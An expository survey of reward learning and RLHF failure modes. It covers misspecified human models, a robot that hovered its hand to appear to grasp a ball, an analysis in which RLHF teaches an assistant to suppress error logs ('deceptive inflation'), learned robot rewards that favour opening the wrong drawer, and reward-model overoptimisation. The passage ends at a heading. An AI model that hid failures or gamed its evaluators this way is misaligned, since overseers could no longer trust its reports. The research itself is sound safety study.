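People infer one another's preferences every day and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set will be enough. A developer might assume, for example, that one recorded reaction is free of bias, or that the reward a designer wrote is good evidence only for the situations they had in mind. Such assumptions may be sensible, but behaviour cannot confirm them, so developers have to defend them on other grounds.

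### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

Christiano makes a related argument about systems that are supposed to do better than people. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes practical obstacles such as limited data. He still considers it wide open.

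A system that only has to match an expert can copy what the expert does, so it doesn't need to solve this problem. But a perfect copy of Alice would also put off the paper until the ninth day. To do better than Alice, the system has to discard her eight days of relaxing as a mistake and keep her wish to finish, and nothing in the table distinguishes the two. The model of her mistakes therefore determines how the system will depart from what she does, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair". The models he describes are very simple, typically random errors with a tendency towards better actions. He doubts that writing down all the ways in which people fall short of rationality would be any easier than modelling human behaviour completely. Models are usually tested for accuracy, which doesn't show which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes.

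Steinhardt suggests the stricter test of judging a model by its predictions in many hypothetical situations as well as the one that produced the data. This would catch the error about the 99 dull days, because a shortcut to the goal is one such situation. It would not settle Steinhardt and Evans's example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse whatever happens. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of situations, yet Steinhardt and Evans would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. People who agree with them are relying on what they know about addiction, which no list of Bob's choices includes.

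### Which wrong models do no harm

No behavioural model is completely right, so it matters how wrong one can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) give exact answers for common models. They analyse cases where a person acts by one rule, researchers assume another, and the data are unlimited. Under their weaker standard, the wrong assumption is harmless if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one. The stricter standard also requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

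The assumption that people act optimally tolerates no misspecification, while the assumption that they are Boltzmann-rational tolerates a good deal. The Boltzmann assumption leads to the correct optimal policies as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, whatever pattern the errors otherwise follow. Under the stricter standard, the person must actually be Boltzmann-rational, and researchers can be wrong only about how strongly the person favors better actions.

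This condition separates random noise from systematic bias. Someone who wants cake and takes it eight times in ten satisfies it, but someone who wants fruit and takes cake eight times in ten does not. A researcher who assumes Boltzmann rationality will wrongly infer that the second person prefers cake. Alice doesn't satisfy the condition either, since the best action on the first day was to work.

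Skalse and Abate also find that nearly all behavioural models are sensitive to errors in the assumed discount rate and in the assumed effects of actions. If either is wrong, the best policies under the inferred reward may not be the best under the true reward. The result for the discount rate, which researchers often choose rather arbitrarily, surprised them. Their standard was strict and counted even a small difference in the best policies as a failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they instead measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

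Even a correct model of the bias may not be enough to infer what someone wants. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) analyses hyperbolic discounters like Alice and supposes that the observer knows the discounting exactly. In its example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, a reward one step later 1/2, and a reward two steps later 1/3. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercise is immediate and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. This person is naive, meaning that they don't foresee the change of mind. A sophisticated person would foresee it and never buy the membership, and a resolute one would stick to the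 plan and exercise.

They prove that, in nearly every environment, such behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous to determine what would be best for someone who discounts at a constant rate or not at all. In the gym example, suppose that a second person likes owning a membership, which is worth 1, while exercising is worth −1.5 and its benefits are worth 1. This person does not plan to exercise, so buying is worth 1. At the gym, the benefits are discounted to 0.5, so exercising is worth −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. Both values are the same as for the first person, so both people buy the membership and go home, and they do so equally often if their choices are equally noisy. Without discounting, however, the first would gain 14 by exercising and the second would lose 0.5. An assistant should encourage only the first to exercise, but it cannot tell from their behaviour which person is which.

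Steinhardt and Evans avoided this difficulty with Alice by fixing in advance how tedious she finds the work, which left R as the only unknown part of her reward. With a real writer, the tedium would also be unknown.

### Narrow tasks, richer models and direct questions

Christiano accepts that inferring goals works in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of error is nearly right. Driving is such a domain, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't. This is somewhat reassuring for specialised systems, but less so for general language models, because developers may use a single reward model to score answers about leases, illnesses and careers.

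Another approach is to build more of what psychologists know into the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, surveys earlier work and reports evidence that this helps. Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology and confirmed that a wrong one can produce large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the models became more accurate. So improving a model is worthwhile even if it stays imperfect, but researchers can only include the biases they know about. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data, in a separate step from the reward, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

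Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models based on resource rationality, the idea that many biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power. Under such models, people would make only certain kinds of mistake, and Alice would be very unlikely to fail at everything she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong had considered a version in which biases were good strategies in the environments of human ancestors. They thought it extremely difficult to apply and objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

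Asking Alice what she wants would help. She would probably say that she wants to finish the paper, and anyone who believed her would reject the conclusion that the optimal model reaches on day six. RLHF is already a way of asking people what they want. But an answer is also behaviour, and the same biases can affect it. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values depend on details as slight as the order of the questions. In a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. People's answers can still be useful, but whoever uses them has to decide which ones to trust and how much to explain before asking.

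One way to decide is to trust the choices people make after they have taken time to reflect, consulted experts or tried the options. Steinhardt and Evans discuss this proposal and say that turning it into a practical and safe algorithm remains a challenge. Each judgement would also take more time and effort to collect, and developers already have too few judgements.

A commenter on Steinhardt's essay argues that misspecification is only a problem for crude methods. The commenter sees learning human values as a research project in anthropology, and argues that a system capable of it would try other models until one appeared well specified, rather than keep fitting a straight line to an obvious curve. Another commenter suspects that a perfect model of a person might have to include every neuron. Even with such a model, Mindermann and Armstrong's result would still apply, because it already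 assumes complete knowledge of the person's behaviour.

A better argument for capable systems is that they could learn from what people have written about procrastination and addiction, and use their judgements about which behaviour is a mistake. This might work well, but the normative assumptions would then come from those judgements, including the bad ones, and developers would still have to choose whose judgements to use when people disagree.

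### Whether there is a preference to find

The argument so far assumes that Alice has some definite R. Steinhardt points out that there may be no utility function that represents a consumer's preferences. Christiano thinks that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of what R is was badly defined than to answer it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend this doubt into a general criticism of what they call the preferentist approach to AI, which assumes that preferences adequately capture what people value and aims to satisfy them.

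In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values. Alice may care about her reputation, a promise to a co-author and her need for rest. Until she has to weigh these against one another, there may be no fact about how many dull days the paper is worth to her. A utility function also requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone choosing between careers in music and medicine may do neither. If she were exactly indifferent, a slightly higher salary in one career would lead her to choose it, but often it does not. A model fitted to her choices will still assign a number to each career.

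Some of the remedies Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss are technical, such as giving an option a range of values or keeping several objectives separate. For assistants with a broad range of tasks, they argue that developers should aim at standards suited to the system's role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, because preferences change with time and context. They also argue that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. Such an assistant might remind Alice of her deadline because good assistants do that, without estimating R. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim that any one of their arguments is decisive.

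*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form their preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. If so, a system could score well on a measure of how well it satisfies people's expressed preferences either by respecting those preferences or by changing them. An assistant that persuaded Alice to stop caring about her paper would score well, because she would then be content to relax.

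These objections are stronger against some learned evaluators than others. A tenant can want the correct notice period without having a complete ranking of possible lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. The objections are more serious when an evaluator gives career advice a single score, because the advice may change the preferences by which it should be judged.

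Agreed standards would not remove the measurement problem either, because someone still has to judge whether an assistant has met them. If developers train an evaluator on those judgements, it will learn the judges' biases and false beliefs along with the standard. But people can read a written standard and object to it, whereas Alice may never learn what value of R a system has inferred for her.

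## The robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball

The tenant in the lease example approved of a summary that lacked the specific thing she wanted, because she believed something false about the summary. One of the first experiments with learned rewards went wrong in the same way.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an algorithm developed with DeepMind's safety team. An agent starts by acting at random in a simulated environment. From time to time, a person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. This is a simple form of RLHF. The algorithm keeps asking for more choices where it is least certain which clip is better. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The accompanying paper, *Deep Reinforcement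 Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, reports that people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

In another task, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, identify the object as a ball and write that the evaluators sometimes believed the hand was holding it. The evaluators wanted the robot to hold the ball, but they were watching flat video, in which a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it. When they chose such a clip, the reward model learned to give hovering a high score. The robot could learn to hover without planning to fool anyone, because hovering got the same approval as grasping and was presumably easier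 to learn.

The designers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, which OpenAI says fixed this particular problem. Collecting more choices between clips of the original kind would not have helped, because every clip lacked information about depth. The fix also depended on someone noticing that the hand was empty. OpenAI describes the case with one short animation and no numbers, so it shows that this kind of failure can happen but not how often.

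### The return that people believe they saw

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general account of such cases. An agent's behaviour produces a sequence of states s, and the true return G(s) is the sum of the rewards along it. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a video or a log file, and different sequences can produce the same observation. Having seen it, the evaluator gives each possible sequence s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)). The return that the evaluator believes in is the average over these possibilities:

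$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and hovering is worth 0, and an evaluator who sees the hand over the ball is 80% sure the robot has grasped it. The believed return is then 0.8 whether or not the robot has grasped the ball.

Lang and colleagues assume that people compare clips by the Bradley–Terry rule, applied to the returns they believe the clips have. Standard RLHF treats these believed returns as true returns. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore recovers the believed return G_obs, up to a constant, and trains the policy π to maximise the average believed return, J_obs(π), when it should maximise the average true return, J(π).

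The two averages would be equal if the evaluator knew exactly which policy the robot was following and reasoned perfectly. Someone who knew that the robot always hovers could give correct feedback without watching a clip. Real evaluators have to guess what the policy does, and the policy keeps changing during training.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can err in either direction. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each sequence:

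$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A bar over E marks the average under a policy. They then compare the trained policy π with a reference policy π_ref, for which they use the truly best policy, and define two failures:

- *Deceptive inflation*: π leads to more overestimation than the reference and looks better than it. In symbols, Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
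- *Overjustification*: π leads to less underestimation than the reference but is truly worse. In symbols, Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

The word "deceptive" here implies no intention. It refers to the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

Their main example is an AI assistant that sets up a computer. It has installed the graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the graphics card. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off, but then a failure is worth −6, because the evaluator dislikes hidden errors. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it may have hidden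 a failure, for a return of −5.

The table gives the average returns for two situations. In the first, an undecided evaluator thinks both explanations of a short log are equally likely, and the installation works half the time. In the second, a suspicious evaluator is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure, and the installation works one time in ten.

| After installing the drivers | Undecided: true return | Undecided: believed return | Suspicious: true return | Suspicious: believed return |
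|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the undecided evaluator, it is best to try the installation openly, but RLHF selects hiding, which is an example of deceptive inflation. A visible failure has a return of −4. A hidden failure has a true return of −5, but it leaves a short log that the evaluator values at −2. With these rewards, RLHF favours hiding until the evaluator's suspicion passes five in six. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in a simulation of this example, the agents' behaviour switched where the formula predicted.

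The suspicious evaluator removes the incentive to hide errors but encourages overjustification. The installation will probably fail, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. But stopping leaves a short log, which looks terrible to this evaluator, so RLHF selects attempting the installation anyway, with any errors left visible. The assistant accepts a real loss to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

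They prove that these are the only ways to fail in this setting. If RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't one that RLHF could have selected, then the selected policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The core of the argument is short. For any policy, the believed return minus the true return equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation:

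$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so its left side is larger. Its right side must therefore be larger too, which means the selected policy has more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy.

### When the true return can be recovered

The white lines gave evaluators a better view. Where that is impossible, developers might instead correct for what the evaluators believe. Suppose they know the probabilities B exactly. They can then look for a return function that explains the choices once they take those beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues prove that the candidates are all the functions of the form

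$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

Here c is a constant, which is harmless because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. G′ is any return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation. The set of these functions is the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the true return up to a constant. Otherwise, no amount of feedback of this kind can do so.

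In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the evaluator's choices reveal only their average value. Both are actually worth 10, but the evaluator would make the same choices if a success with error messages on were worth 0 and one with them off were worth 20. A system that inferred those values would hide errors even though its model of the evaluator's beliefs was correct.

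In another of the paper's examples, the true return can be recovered. The assistant installs NumPy, a Python package, and the installer prints nothing when it succeeds. If the evaluator takes the lack of output as a sign of success, standard RLHF teaches the assistant to skip the installation. If the evaluator doesn't, the assistant learns to print a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to read. Only one log is ambiguous, because it could mean either a silent success or no attempt. Other logs already determine the value of stopping without an attempt, so the evaluator's judgement of the ambiguous log determines the one remaining unknown, the value of a silent success.

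Lang and colleagues tested these predictions with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they had written. Standard RLHF failed in all four situations, the two in the table and two with NumPy. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, but still hid errors from the undecided evaluator. The researchers attributed its success with the suspicious evaluator, despite a remaining ambiguity, to luck.

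Nobody knows a real person's beliefs this precisely. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results on misspecified models of people's choices. However, the guarantee weakens as the beliefs get closer to creating an ambiguity, and it depends on the assumption that people choose by the Bradley–Terry rule.

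### Modelling what evaluators believe

People who watch a robot or read a log don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe their beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. Each feature has a true strength in what happened, a strength the evaluator believes it had, and a value to the evaluator. The true return is the sum of each feature's true strength times its value, and the feedback is the same sum with the believed strengths.

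If developers know that the evaluator mistakenly believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can credit the approval to grasping, even though the robot was only hovering. The same method applies when evaluators see everything but can't judge it, for example because they lack the time or skill to tell whether a mathematical proof is correct.

An ambiguity can remain here too. Suppose that in every clip the evaluator sees the hand in line with the ball and also believes the hand is grasping it. The feedback then gives only the combined value of the two features. A clip in which the hand is in line with the ball but visibly open would separate their values. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible course of events can be written as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes are present when seeing various observations. They call such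 a belief model complete.

They also point out that a belief model can be trivially correct. For example, its only feature could be goodness, with a true strength in each sequence and a believed strength in each observation. But anyone who could write down this model would already know the true return. Belief modelling therefore helps only if it is easier to find out what evaluators believe than what they value. This is plausible for the robot hand, since anyone who knows the camera angle can guess the mistake. It is less clear for an evaluator reading a long technical argument.

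Since developers don't know which features an evaluator uses, Lang and Forré relax the requirement. The developers' model may use different features, as long as it can represent every combination of return and feedback that the true model allows. If it is also complete, it can replace the true model. A model meets the relaxed requirement if some linear translation from its features to the evaluator's agrees with the evaluator's beliefs about each observation. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to supply the features, because such models may already represent most of the concepts people use. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is theoretical and includes no experiments with real evaluators.

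The approach assumes that each of the evaluator's features has a true strength in the world. The robot either grasped the ball or it didn't, but some other things people care about are harder to determine.

### Wentworth's pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI system that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a little-known country. The person would much prefer a world without it, but probably won't notice it in the pictures, so they will rank the two worlds about equally. If the pictures do include mass graves, most likely in a news broadcast, the person will rank that world low. The system may then learn that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

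So far this is the problem of the robot hand on a larger scale, and the lesson is that a system should serve what people value, not their estimates of it. Wentworth argues that this lesson is harder to state than it seems. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and not just to be told that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a system meant to help this person should do.

People seem to care about the actual state of the world, including parts they will never see. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. This is difficult to combine with the fact that people seem to care about the world in terms of people, trees and homes, which are latent variables in their own picture of it, rather than in terms of its most basic physical description. They had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Wentworth asks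 which things in the world, if any, these latent variables point to. He calls this the pointers problem and considers it the main conceptual obstacle to building AI systems that pursue what people want.

He makes the problem precise with an idealised person who chooses actions to maximise expected utility. The utility depends on variables in the person's model of the world, most of which the person never observes. The person can choose between two actions without calculating the total utility, by comparing the actions' effects on the few variables they influence. People can therefore value the happiness of strangers without ever thinking about them, but choices that don't affect those strangers give no evidence of how much people value their happiness. This adds to the difficulties that Mindermann and Armstrong found, because it arises even for someone who reasons perfectly.

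Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem. They can't predict all the effects of a system's actions, and their predictions may be wrong. An action may not even fit their view of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted most people's view of the world a thousand years ago.

Steinhardt's warning about misspecified models, discussed above, concerned the system's model of a person, which designers can improve. Wentworth thinks the pointers problem is worse because it comes from the person's own model of the world, which designers can't choose. Even a system with a perfect model of the world would have to use either that model or the person's. If it uses the person's, it will make the person's mistakes. If it uses the more accurate one, that model may contain nothing corresponding to the variables the person cares about.

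He doesn't think every case is hopeless. Trees, for example, form a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tells an observer something about others. An alien with very different concepts could discover the same pattern. But it isn't clear how a system could recognise which of a person's concepts match such a pattern, or how it could find the pattern.

One reviewer, whose critique was posted with the essay, considers the question important but not new. The AI researcher Peter de Blanc had already described a similar "ontological crisis", in which an agent replaces its model of the world and has to reinterpret its goals. The reviewer mainly criticizes Wentworth for treating the person's model as fixed, whereas people learn. They start with many hypotheses about the world, and their values have to make sense under all of them. The reviewer proposes defining the person's values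 in a basic model that leaves a great deal open. Each more detailed theory of the world would then need a rule that maps its states to states of the basic model. For example, someone could value other people's happiness in the basic model, and an ancient and a modern theory of matter could each specify which arrangements of matter count as a happy person.

This explains how someone can want something definite before knowing what the world is made of. But the basic model can't change, so someone whose basic model included ghosts would still have a problem. The reviewer also asks how the system could do better than the person if it starts from the person's own hypotheses and the person already acts almost as well as those hypotheses allow. The suggested answer is that the system has other sources of information, including access to a computer.

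Another possible reply is that people can trust those who know more about things they themselves understand only roughly. A gardener who wants healthy soil may trust a soil scientist who measures nothing called health. She needs good reason to believe that the scientist's judgements follow what she cares about, but she doesn't need to translate between their concepts. This makes the problem more manageable, but her reasons for trust come from her own understanding of the world, and a persuasive system could give her bad reasons.

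In a later review of his own essay, Wentworth says its contribution was to make the problem mathematically clear. He had been thinking about how to pay people for work when nobody can tell afterwards how well they did it. In one of his cases, a customer pays a company to engrave names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system. If the company leaves the names off, the customer may never know. The company would then get the same thumbs-up and the same payment as if it had engraved them.

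### The wrong drawer

In Wentworth's hard cases, it isn't clear what a word refers to, but a learned evaluator can misjudge even a phrase as clear as "the middle drawer". In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that score a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Developers increasingly use such models in place of hand-written rewards. They usually check whether the reward model scores successes higher than failures, and whether the robot succeeds more often after training. Luo and colleagues found that both checks can pass while the robot learns to do the wrong thing more often.

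In Luo and colleagues' main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot did not do this and instead opened the upper drawer, which was already partly open, by more than another 20 millimetres. The simulator recorded outcomes independently of the reward model. Before reward training, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer instead 14.1% of the time. They then trained it with different rewards, for 5,040 attempts in each run, and tested it on 512 fixed starting conditions. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are published reward models for robots. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over three to five training runs.

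| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion, as the simulator measures it | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with the other drawers put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Training on true task completion barely changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures, so the learned rewards caused the increase. The results were similar on a real robot arm, in 120 trials for each reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion. The difference between the two rewards could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so it is clearer that Robometer led to more of these failures than how many more.

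Robometer had the relevant evidence in its images, unlike the evaluators in 2017. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named, so adding white lines to the images would not have helped.

The usual test of the reward model missed this because most failures were easy to recognise. The model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance. Those attempts were about a sixth of all failures. In most of the others the robot had made little progress, and successes outscored them about 91% of the time, which kept the overall figure high.

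The second check passed because training replaced ordinary failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. With a KL penalty of weight β, ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is its score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When β is large enough that training changes the probabilities only slightly, a type of outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the ordinary failures must have averaged about 0.18.

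In a rough calculation where every attempt has the average score of its type and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 23%. The measured rates after training were about 27% and 25%. Training can make wrong-drawer failures more common even if the reward model scores them below successes, as long as it scores them well above the robot's typical failure.

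This gives developers a test they can run before training. They let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes and compare the average scores. They need to compare wrong-object failures with the attempts those failures would replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube rather than a decoy, and the starting policy chose between them by position. Picking the decoy therefore replaced picking the right cube, so those were the two outcomes to compare. Luo and colleagues tested three arrangements and predicted trouble in only one, where the decoy stood in the position that Robometer scored higher. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of their main studies, and in seven of these they had made the prediction before training.

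They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the upper drawer then earned no extra reward, and the increase in wrong-drawer failures disappeared, as the last row of the table shows. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

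The evidence covers two simulated tasks and one task on a real robot. The repair needs a simulator that can put objects back, but the test can be done without one because people can label the first few hundred attempts by watching videos. They have to know which mistake to look for and be able to see it. In the 2017 task, evaluators labelling the original videos would have counted some attempts that left the hand empty as successes.

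## Summaries optimised against a reward model

Luo and colleagues trained every robot for the same number of attempts. Varying the amount of training shows how far training can raise a policy's score from a reward model before the results get worse. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) varied it for a policy that wrote short summaries of Reddit posts.

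"Learning to summarize from human feedback" used about 65,000 comparisons, in which a labeller picked the better of two summaries, for RLHF with a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the human-written summaries.

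Stiennon and colleagues also trained several policies with different KL penalties, using an earlier version of the reward model, and had labellers compare the results with human-written reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, the labellers' ratings fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

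These labellers could read each post in full, whereas the people who watched the robot hand were mistaken about what they saw. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, so the weak point was probably the reward model's prediction of their judgements. The model did well on many tests. For example, when the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it gave too much weight to length. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher about two thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three quarters of the time. The model also scored a post's title repeated twice above the title alone in about 42% of cases.

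The older alternative was ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues tested it by generating up to 2,048 summaries of a post and keeping the one with the highest score. Quality peaked with both ROUGE and the reward models, but sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE.

### A large model in place of people

Measuring that limit precisely takes many human judgements, because the differences in quality are small and researchers need judgements at many points during optimisation. To avoid collecting so many, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human rankings, called it the gold reward model, and treated its score as the true objective.

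The researchers used the gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. On most of these labels they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. They then optimised a policy's answers for a proxy's score and checked the gold score as they went, without needing human labour.

They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the policy stays as it is. It writes n answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary answers depends only on n, provided that ties are negligible:

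$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence grows slowly, from about 5.9 for n = 1,000 to about 10 for n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues left out the KL penalty in most of the reinforcement learning runs.

### The two curves

The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. To describe the shape, Gao and colleagues use the square root of the KL divergence as the distance d from the starting policy, and set the average gold score at the start to zero. Two formulas fit the results well:

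$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β is how fast that gain wears off. The best place to stop optimising is where the gold score peaks. For best-of-n, this is at d = α/(2β), and the score is back to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

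Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula still predicted the gold score well. The formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

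*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later tested methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often the language model GPT-4 judged a policy's answers better than those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length during training did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

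The distance d is useful only for comparing runs of the same method, because reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Stiennon and colleagues had already found, using human ratings, that the two methods produced summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, but that the policy trained by reinforcement learning had moved further in KL divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

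### Larger reward models and more labels

Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the proxy. Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough to predict the height of the peak. For reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across proxy sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Even a small drop in β changes the peak considerably. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

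More labels also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less, since it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring, because a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner, but the evidence comes from only two sizes of an old model. Gao and colleagues thought their systems were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

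### The gold model's own mistakes

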